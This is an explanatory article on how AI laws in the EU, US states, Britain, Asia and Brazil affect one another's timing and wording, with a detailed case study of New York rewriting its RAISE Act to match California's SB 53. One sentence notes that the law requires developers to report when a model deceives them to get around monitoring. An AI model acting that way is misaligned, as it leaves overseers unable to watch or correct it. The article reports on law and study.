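# How AI laws made at the same time in different jurisdictions affect each other's timing and content

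## The laws being made at the same time, and the stages they pass through

The European Union (EU) adopted the first comprehensive artificial intelligence (AI) law, the AI Act, in 2024. California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and Japan have since enacted AI laws, Brazil's congress is considering a bill, and British politicians are still debating whether the country needs one. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, keeps a running list called *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). It covered 68 countries by May 2026, though it counts inquiries and seminars as well as statutes.

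A jurisdiction is a body with power to make law for a territory, such as a country, a US state or the EU. These jurisdictions are making laws about AI at the same time, and the laws largely apply to the same few companies. A law in one jurisdiction may therefore speed up, delay or change a law in another. Whether one law influenced another in a given case depends first on the order of events, which depends on which of each law's many dates are compared.

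### From consultation to review

Lawmaking usually starts with *consultation*, when a government publishes its ideas and invites comment before committing to a text. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and opened a broad public consultation the same year, according to the European Parliament briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. The *proposal* is the formal draft that goes to the legislature. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the Commission's proposal to 21 April 2021. In the United States and Britain, the equivalent step is the introduction of a bill, which is a much weaker sign of a coming law because any member of Congress can introduce one and most bills never become law.

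*Adoption* is the legislature's final approval. In the EU, two bodies must approve the same text: the elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, Parliament voted for the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May. *Signature* followed on 13 June 2024. This step is a formality in the EU, but the governor of a US state can veto a bill or bargain over changes before signing it.

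*Entry into force* is the day the text becomes law. For the AI Act this was 1 August 2024, when hardly anyone had to do anything yet. The *application date*, from which a company must obey a particular duty, matters more to companies, and the AI Act has several. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* starts with the first prohibitions in February 2025, followed by duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 and transparency rules in August 2026, and ends in August 2028. The AI Omnibus, an amending law formally called the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the last dates. Official calendars can differ. The Commission gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a regulatory sandbox running (a supervised programme in which companies test AI systems), while the Council of the EU gives the deadline as 2 December 2027.

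*Enforcement* starts when an authority gains the power to investigate and punish. Developers of the most advanced models had to comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until a year later. The Commission says that during that year its AI Office received information from developers and held technical talks with them about how they assess and reduce risks.

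The last stage is *review*. Under the Act's review clause (European Commission, *Article 112*), the Commission must consider every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need amending. It must also report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and propose amendments if the findings call for them. A review clause schedules a time when lawmakers can revise a law in light of foreign experience, without anyone having to reopen it specially.

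Which jurisdiction went first can depend on which date is used. The EU and California both place duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, California through a law known by its bill number, SB 53. The EU adopted its duties in May 2024, about sixteen months before California did in September 2025. The EU's duties also applied first, in August 2025, five months before California's in January 2026. But California could enforce its duties first, because its attorney general could seek penalties as soon as SB 53 took effect, while the European Commission had to wait until August 2026.

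### Rules for uses and rules for developers

Most AI laws regulate either what people do with AI or the companies that build the most capable models, but the EU's AI Act regulates both.

The EU AI Act's rules on uses focus on high-risk systems, meaning AI systems whose errors can seriously harm people. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A system can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. The duties cover matters such as risk management, testing and the quality of training data, and they can apply to a bank or a recruitment agency that has never trained a model. The rules also ban some practices outright. The newest ban,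 on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Rules for developers concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify these by a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which the law applies. The EU's threshold for its strictest model duties is 10^25 operations, while California and New York both chose 10^26, ten times higher. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*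 (2026) describes these as including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and offensive cyber capabilities. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 EU document that developers can use to show they meet these duties.

The American state laws are narrower. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with California's SB 53. Both apply to frontier developers, companies that train models above the compute threshold, and add duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. New York defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to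 over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 closely resembles these laws, with one major addition, annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

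The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management at AI companies was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

The AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for AI used in hiring or credit scoring, but enforcement for frontier models began on the date the Act originally set. The common claim that the EU delayed its AI Act is therefore true of only one of the two families.

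South Korea's act covers both "high-impact" uses of AI and systems above a compute threshold. China's rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, regardless of how the services are used or who trained the model.

### The calendar in December 2026

The United States has federal AI bills but no general federal AI statute. According to Wiley, the Trump administration wants a comprehensive federal law to replace differing state laws. Other proposals would go much further than any state has. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) discusses a September 2026 bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI.

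Britain is the hardest case to place, because it has no AI bill but does have a bill with some AI provisions. It relies on existing law in areas such as data protection, product safety and employment. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded that this might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further and identified ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

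Meanwhile, ministers turned to a bill already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to consider using it for AI measures such as the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Much of the bill's AI content will therefore still be at the consultation stage after the bill passes. The House of Commons took up the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A dedicated AI law looks further off. On 7 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such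 a law could cut Britain off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

AI laws in Asia are further along, and their duties are often lighter. Simpson's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* describes South Korea's AI Framework Act, completed in January 2025, as combining transparency and safety requirements with support for industry. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 encourages companies to cooperate with government safety measures and lets the government name companies that use AI to violate human rights. China has had Interim Measures for generative AI services since August 2023 and has added rules on labelling AI-generated content. The Inter-Parliamentary Union classes the Interim Measures as an administrative guideline from several agencies because the legislature never passed them. In Brazil, Bill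 2338/2023, a framework for high-risk systems that draws on the EU AI Act, passed the Senate in December 2024 and then went to a special committee of the lower house.

| Process | Family | Stage in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Uses | In force; main duties do not apply yet | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in products |
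| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Duties apply; enforcement began 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027, deadline for models on the market before August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers | In effect since 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, first annual state recommendations on updating its definitions |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers | Governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027, takes effect |
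| Illinois SB 315 | Developers | Governor signed in July 2026 | January 2027, takes effect; audits from 2028 |
| US federal bills | Both | Before Congress | 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends and unpassed bills lapse |
| United Kingdom | Neither yet | No AI bill; cyber security bill back in the Commons on 24 November | Mid-January 2027, when a government reply to the MPs' report is due by convention |
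| South Korea, AI Framework Act | Both | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period on fines of at least a year | January 2027 at the earliest for fines |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Neither; mostly voluntary | In force | None fixed |
| China | Services | Agency rules in force; no general AI statute | None fixed |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Uses | In a committee of the lower house (position in May 2026) | Vote in the lower house, no date |

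Many dates fall in January 2027, and much of this clustering comes from routine legislative calendars. In California and Illinois, new statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January, and a U.S. Congress always ends in early January of an odd year.

### Why the calendars do not line up

Many of the gaps between these dates come from how each legislature works and would exist whatever the subject. Most American state legislatures hold short annual sessions. New York's regular session runs from January to early June, Illinois's spring session ends on 31 May, and California's legislature finishes for the year in late August or mid-September. Texas holds a 140-day regular session every second year. A bill that misses one session generally waits for the next, so a sponsor who wants to respond to a foreign law may have either a few weeks or most of a year to do so.

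After a state legislature passes a bill, the bill goes to the governor to sign. In Illinois the legislature has 30 days to send it, and the governor then has 60 days to act on it. California's governor has about a month at the end of the session. In New York the governor's deadline starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, and the legislature can delay that for months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The rewriting that followed lasted until March. California's governor signed SB 53 in September, between the RAISE Act's passage and its signing.

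EU law takes longer because two institutions must each settle a position before they bargain with each other. On the AI Act, the Council reached its position in December 2022, twenty months after the proposal, and Parliament reached its own in June 2023. Negotiators then met in five different months, ending with three days of talks that produced a deal on 9 December 2023. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. New technology is bound to arrive during a process that long. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council settled its position, and Parliament's version had a layered set of rules for general-purpose AI, including generative models. The same procedure can go much faster under pressure. The AI Omnibus took only eight months because the EU had to finish it before the original August 2026 date for high-risk systems, which it did with six days to spare.

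The British Parliament works in sessions that usually last about a year. The government announces its main bills in the King's Speech at the start of a session, and a bill that has not passed by the end lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. A government that changes its mind about AI partway through a session therefore has little time for a new bill and good reason to amend one already under way. Chinese agencies don't face this timetable because they can issue measures without a vote of the legislature.

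So many legislative calendars overlap that some law is nearly always advancing shortly after another, so close timing alone doesn't show that one influenced the other. For any pair of laws, we need to find out whether one jurisdiction speeds up, waits or postpones when the other acts, and whether the content of one law changes because of the other. New York's RAISE Act raises both questions. The governor signed it three months after California's governor signed SB 53, and the final text has California's thresholds. The shared thresholds are hard to explain by chance, but the timing is weaker evidence because New York governors sign many bills in December.

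## How to tell influence from coincidence

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice changes the probability or content of another's. Copying is the most familiar form, but diffusion also occurs when a government holds back because another has not acted. Showing diffusion in a particular case requires both a plausible route by which the earlier choice could have affected the later one and some reason to think the second government would otherwise have acted differently.

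### Four mechanisms

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four routes by which policies spread. *Learning* means officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have succeeded. North Dakota's plan for AI in schools is probably an example, since *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that it builds on North Carolina's. *Economic competition* means officials weigh what they stand to lose or gain if other places have different rules. The British business secretary did this when he warned that a national AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

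*Imitation* means copying a leader in order to resemble it, with little regard for what the policy does. Brazil's borrowing from the EU AI Act may be partly imitation. In Shipan and Volden's illustration, a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. *Coercion* is pressure from a government with power over the other. President Trump's order of December 2025 is an example. It threatened states with the loss of federal infrastructure funds over their AI laws, according to Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*.

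Real cases mix these. New York may have taken California's thresholds because they seemed to work, because California is the state to follow, or because companies wanted a single rulebook. One case can't settle which, but a large number of cases sometimes can. Shipan and Volden studied three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, and gave each mechanism its own measure:

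- for learning, the share of the state's population that already lived under a similar city law;
- for competition, the population of nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own;
- for imitation, whether the nearest bigger city had the law;
- for coercion, whether the state had passed its own law or barred local ones.

All four mechanisms mattered. When Shipan and Volden tested imitation alone, a law in the nearest bigger city made adoption three times as likely in a given year. When they put all four measures into one model, the same law raised the odds by only about 58%. Much of what had looked like imitation was learning from cities across the state. Testing only one mechanism will tend to overstate its effect by including the effects of the others.

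### Common cause

Several governments may also act at once because of a common cause, an outside event such as a new model or an incident, without influencing each other. For example, two legislatures may take up AI in the same month because members of both saw the same model release.

State guidance on AI in schools is a fairly clear example of coincidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Oregon's education department published guidance in August 2023 and California's published its own in September, making them the first two states to do so. Memon and colleagues examined the latest version of each state's guidance and found that neither Oregon's nor California's cites any other state. Students in both states had started using the same chatbot, which is enough to explain why both departments acted that year.

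Governments may also act alike because they have similar traits. Denford and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, looked for combinations of state traits associated with many or few AI bills. They counted 385 bills, with at least one in every state, but give the period as January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and as the 2025 session in another. Two combinations were associated with high activity: a young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. Six states had both combinations, including California, New York and Illinois, the three states with laws on frontier developers. Those three might have passed similar laws even if none had known what the others were doing. The Brookings analysis can't show whether they would have, because it doesn't measure what other states had already done.

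Laws with a common cause can still influence each other. A model release may put AI on the agenda of twenty governments at once, which would explain the timing of their bills, but the bills may have similar content because the other governments copied the wording of the first one finished.

### Evidence that separates the two

The order of events is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. It can rule out a claim of influence, since drafters can't copy a text that doesn't exist yet, but it can't establish one when so many jurisdictions are legislating at once. Public dates can also mislead, because drafts circulate before anyone introduces them and a government may react to a law it only expects elsewhere.

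Shared wording is much stronger evidence against a common cause than shared timing is. The release of a new chatbot may prompt two legislatures to act at the same time, but it would not lead them to write the same forty-word sentence independently.

Officials' stated reasons can be enough to establish influence, as when Wisconsin's school guidance presents material as "borrowed from" Washington state. They are also the main evidence about governments that hold back from legislating, such as Britain's, because there is no legal text to compare. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, point out a practical problem with asking officials later, which is that the people who made the decision may have left and those who remain may misremember. Officials may also have an interest in the answer. A governor can make a bill look moderate by pointing to another state's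 law, and a sponsor may prefer not to mention a lobbyist's draft.

Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without another jurisdiction's influence. Occasionally events come close to an experiment. Shipan and Volden mention a North Carolina law that barred new local smoking rules but gave towns three months in which they could still pass their own. Local governments passed 89 in those three months, compared with 16 in all the time before. Opinion about smoking can't have changed that much in three months, so the deadline almost certainly caused the rush. AI lawmaking has produced few changes this abrupt, and researchers usually have to estimate statistically what would have happened otherwise.

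### Event history analysis

The standard method is event history analysis, which Berry and Berry brought to the study of state laws in their work on state lotteries. It estimates the chance that a state adopts a law in a given year, based on the state's own traits and what other states have already done.

1. Choose an event and a unit of time. Theirs were the adoption of a lottery and the calendar year.
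2. List the governments that could still adopt, known as the *risk set*. Berry and Berry started with the 48 contiguous states in 1964, the year New Hampshire adopted the first lottery, and followed them to 1986. A state left the set once it had adopted.
3. Make one row of data for each state in each year it remained in the set. Enter 1 if the state adopted a lottery that year and 0 if it did not.
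4. Add the state's own traits to each row, such as its budget position, average income, share of religious fundamentalists and closeness to an election for governor. Then add the number of bordering states that already had a lottery.
5. Estimate how much each of these changes the yearly chance of adoption while holding the others constant.

In symbols, the chance that state *i* adopts in year *t* is

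P(*i*,*t*) = Φ(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *cN*)

where the *x*s are the state's own traits, *N* is the number of bordering states that have already adopted, and Φ is a function (the cumulative normal distribution) that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient *c* measures the influence of neighbours. If bordering states adopted lotteries at similar times only because they resembled each other, *c* should fall to nearly zero once the *x*s are in the equation.

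Berry and Berry estimated *c*, the effect of each neighbour with a lottery, at 0.27. The effect was statistically significant, though only about 3% of the 857 rows recorded an adoption. For a state whose own traits give it a 2.3% chance of adopting a lottery in a given year when no neighbour has one, one neighbour with a lottery raises the chance to about 4.2%, and two raise it to about 7.2%.

The estimate has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, a count of neighbours can't identify the mechanism, because officials may have learned from the state next door or may have worried that their own residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. Second, the lottery equation has no term for the year. If enthusiasm for lotteries was rising everywhere, later years would have had both more adopting neighbours and more adoptions, and *c* would include some of that national trend. In their study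 of cities, Shipan and Volden gave every year its own term, which absorbs anything that affects all cities equally. In a study of AI laws, such terms would absorb the effect of a model release that all states shared. The estimate would then depend on differences, within the same year, between states more and less exposed to earlier laws.

A state-by-year study of frontier-model laws would have very little data. Fifty states over the four years from 2023 to 2026 make at most 200 rows, and only three of them, for California, New York and Illinois, would record an adoption. Three adoptions are too few to separate the effects of income, party and other states' laws. It is also unclear which states should count as neighbours, since companies offer AI models nationwide. Memon and colleagues found that school guidance from states in the same region had no more sources in common than guidance from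 different regions.

### How much do AI bills copy?

Researchers have therefore mostly studied bills, which are far more numerous than laws. The number depends on what counts as an AI bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) lists 210 from that year's state sessions, while other trackers count over 1,000, because the Forum leaves out bills that only mention AI in passing and those on subjects such as elections and housing. Langehennig and Roney's *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (2026) identifies 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills. A quarter of the AI bills only set up task forces, studies or reports. Whether a study finds copying "common" or "rare" depends partly on how many such bills are in its sample.

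Bills can also spread without becoming law. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), a follow-up by Denford and colleagues, found that 38.6% of bills on how governments should manage AI had passed, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency. Richer states, which introduce the most bills, had higher failure rates.

Two studies compare the wording of AI bills. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper of April 2026, covers more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. It reports that copying between states is rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. Kim's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), which uses a sample of the same size and period, explains the repetition. Legislators reintroduce their own failed bills in later sessions, or file near-identical bills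 in the same session to signal support. Neither practice involves influence from another state, so a high overall rate of similarity among AI bills is weak evidence of diffusion between states.

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a joint study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), write that bills often copy language from other bills or from templates. They gathered 1,804 bills (1,564 from the states and 240 from Congress) introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They compared each with three *model bills*, templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. These came from Workday (a human resources software company), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the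 template, each at least ten words long, scored 80% or more against the bill's text on a measure of text similarity.

By that test, 12 bills resembled the Lawyers' Committee template, nine resembled Workday's and four resembled ALEC's. That is at most 25 of 1,804 bills, or about 1.4%, so the two studies' numbers are closer than their descriptions suggest.

They also measure different things, which could make their results differ. Pham and colleagues looked for matches with three known templates, so they would miss a bill copied straight from another state's bill unless it also resembled a template. Their ten-sentence minimum excludes a bill that copies only a definition or two, the kind of copying the conference paper found most often. They cut the 245 longest bills down to the passages around AI-related keywords, keeping on average 23% of the words, which removed any copied text elsewhere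 in those bills. Their results also depend on the threshold they chose for a match. A 2024 investigation by the news site The Record had found six state bills that resembled Workday's template. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of them, but a Connecticut bill fell short of their threshold and an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed met it.

The low rates may also reflect where AI bills come from. Gray and co-authors (2018) compared bill texts for 12 policies that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014. They found that less professional legislatures, those with fewer resources for drafting, copied more text from earlier adopters. New York, Massachusetts and California introduced about a quarter of the state bills in the ACLU sample, and all three have full-time legislatures with enough staff to rewrite what they borrow.

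Copying is easier to find in school guidance, where an agency can publish advice without a vote. Memon and colleagues studied 1,539 pages of documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming's guidance repeats word for word a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative on AI in education, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template. Across all the documents, the researchers counted 88 nearly identical sentences and 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. The phrase count makes the copying look more extensive than it is because the phrases overlap, so one copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them.

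Direct borrowing between states was much rarer. Twenty-one of the 36 jurisdictions cited another state's work, 61 times in total, but only eight of those citations acknowledged taking something specific. The other 53 were footnotes, reference lists and suggestions for further reading. Most citations went to a few early publishers, including Washington state, whose guidance Memon helped to write. The non-profit TeachAI appeared as a source in 28 of the 36 documents. Much of the similarity between states' guidance therefore comes from TeachAI, and a researcher who compared only the states' documents could easily mistake it for influence between states.

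### What shared text cannot show

Matching text alone does not show who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's template, which became public only in March 2024. Workday may have shared it privately with legislators before then, or may have based it on those bills. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell which. They had more evidence about the federal AI Civil Rights Act, which follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence, except that it omits a part on data security. The Committee published its template in December 2023, the bill followed in September 2024, and the Committee endorsed it. The dates and the endorsement establish that the bill drew on the template.

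Two laws may also match because both borrow from a third text. If two states each take their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the definitions will agree word for word even if neither legislature has read the other's bill. A handbook from Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, traces legal definitions of AI to their predecessors and is a good way to check for shared sources. Definitions make up most of the small amount of text that states appear to copy from each other, so some of that text may come from a shared source instead.

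Laws are sometimes similar because a group planned them that way. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the third part of what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set of laws. If the same advocates worked on bills in three states, the order in which governors signed them would reflect legislative calendars more than one state's influence on another. Even so, the first two laws may have made the third easier to pass. Testing that would require evidence about votes and negotiations rather than wording.

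It is also a mistake to infer independence from different wording. The most important parts of a frontier-model law may be a few numbers, such as its compute and revenue thresholds. A legislature could copy both thresholds and rewrite every sentence around them, and a test that looks for long matching passages would find almost no similarity. A decision to drop or delay a bill gives such a test even less text to match.

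All of these studies concern American jurisdictions, which mostly legislate in one language and within one legal tradition. Pham and colleagues had to leave out Puerto Rico's bills because they were in Spanish. Comparing the EU AI Act with South Korea's law would mean matching translations, where a shared phrase may be the translator's choice. *The politics of AI governance*, a research project at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, is examining how AI policies spread between countries. For now, claims about influence between countries rest mainly on individual cases, where researchers can use successive drafts and officials' explanations to see what changed after another government acted.

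## Copying: how one law's wording enters another

Laws in different jurisdictions can share wording for three reasons. In *copying*, drafters take text from another jurisdiction's bill or law. In *joint drafting*, legislators from several jurisdictions write a text together before any of them passes it. With a *shared source*, each jurisdiction takes the same words from a third document. Only copying is clear evidence that one legislature's choice changed another's.

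New York's RAISE Act is probably the best-documented case of copying in AI law. The bill the legislature passed, the California law the governor preferred and the compromise between them are all public, and reporters covered the negotiations as they happened.

### How California's text reached New York

The common source is another California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties and similar harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and convened experts to recommend a different approach. Their work led to SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach as "very light-touch".

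The New York sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, also drew on SB 1047. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025) traces the RAISE Act to lessons from that bill's failure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed in June 2025, reuses several of SB 1047's terms, including the "safety and security protocol" that a developer must write and the "critical harm" that the protocol must guard against. Both bills also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

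New York's legislators could not have copied SB 53 at that point, because most of its final text had not been written. Newsom's experts published their final report in June, and Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of both California bills, rewrote SB 53 in July to reflect their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

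New York's legislature passed its bill on 12 June but did not deliver it to Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States, a database of state legislation. In those six months, California enacted a law on the same subject. If the legislature had delivered the bill in the summer, Hochul could still have demanded changes, but her staff would have had to write them without California's law to copy from.

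New York Governor Kathy Hochul sent the bill back with its whole text crossed out. People who had seen the replacement told Axios that it was nearly word for word SB 53 (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) gives the same account, based on a copy of the draft. Legislators took the draft as a final offer and expected a veto if they refused.

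MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a New York governor can rewrite a bill this way through *chapter amendments*. The governor signs the bill as passed, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill that makes the agreed changes. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect ninety days later, on 19 March 2026. She signed the amendments on 27 March. On paper, the legislature's version, including its ban on releasing unsafe models, seems to have been in force for eight days.

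In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Technology companies made a different argument for using the text of California's SB 53. Julie Samuels, head of the industry group Tech:NYC, told reporters that matching laws in the two states would amount to a national standard. Learning from SB 53's results can't have played much part, because the law had not yet taken effect when Hochul proposed using its text.

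New York's governor would probably have weakened the bill even without SB 53. Lapowsky reports in Transformer, a news site, that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent over $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. A political committee funded by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that this had scared the governor. Her spokesperson replied that donations do not affect government decisions.

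Lobbying explains why the governor wanted a weaker bill better than it explains her choice of wording. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and the governor's draft ignored those preferences. If her office had only been collecting the industry's objections, it would have had no reason to remove passages the industry liked. It removed them because it was adopting SB 53's text as a whole.

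### Traces of the original

The New York State Senate (2026) published the amending bill in January. The bill's opening findings praise New York's "remarkable public and private universities", the same phrase that California's legislature used about its own universities in SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Both texts list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, a more natural example for California than for New York. The New York drafters left out two of California's findings, one about Newsom's expert group and one about whistleblowers, whom New York's act does not cover.

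New York's drafters also seem to have missed a cross-reference. Both laws require the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California puts this duty in its section on transparency, and a later section refers back to that section to exempt the summaries from public records law. New York moved the duty to its section on reporting, but its exemption still refers to the section on transparency. A shared mistake is good evidence of copying, since two drafters working separately are unlikely to make the same one. This leftover reference is nearly as good, because it makes sense only in California's arrangement.

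### Three texts compared

| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | As California |
| Companies | Those that have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | As California |
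| Harm to people | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | As California |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
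| Office that receives reports | Attorney general and the homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The change from computing costs to revenue matters most for companies that spend investors' money and sell little. Under the passed bill, such a company would have had to meet every duty once its computing costs reached $100 million. Under California's test, it faces only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The amendments also removed the clause on *distillation*, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which the sponsors had included to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

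Some of the imported text is stricter than what it replaced. The passed bill applied only to large developers, whereas California's law requires any developer above the compute threshold to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report serious incidents. The casualty threshold for a catastrophe also fell by about half. California's definition also lacks a test that was in the passed bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the bill counted harm inflicted by another person against a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the harm was a foreseeable and preventable result.

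The largest loss was the passed bill's ban on releasing unsafe models. California's law and the amended act instead require large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risks before a release. Both allow fines for a company that breaks its own framework, so a developer that promised not to release a dangerous model and then did could be fined, though the developer writes that promise itself. The passed bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop, while the amended act mentions only fines.

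New York's 72-hour deadline is only a partial win for the legislature, because it applies to California's definition of an incident, which is much narrower than the one in the passed bill. Under the passed bill, a developer had to report the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. Lapowsky describes California's language as requiring disclosure only after harm has occurred, which is right with one exception. Developers must also report when a model, outside a test, deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

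### What New York kept

The sponsors won back some of what they had lost in the ten days before Hochul signed. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her proposal had California's 15-day reporting deadline and covered only incidents that had definitely taken place. The final text requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Two small wording changes also came from the legislature's side. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each risk, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. It is unclear whether a court would treat these differently.

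The new office, part of the state's financial regulator, may matter more because it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without a new vote of the legislature. California's law gives its agencies no comparable power, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's requirements could therefore diverge from California's through regulation, even though the state has just adopted California's text. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Neither SB 53 nor the passed bill had similar requirements.

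Other differences remain from the passed bill, such as the exemption for university research and the limit to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Bores argued afterwards that the result proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling" on AI safety. He has a point about the number of clauses, but the core of the act comes from California's law.

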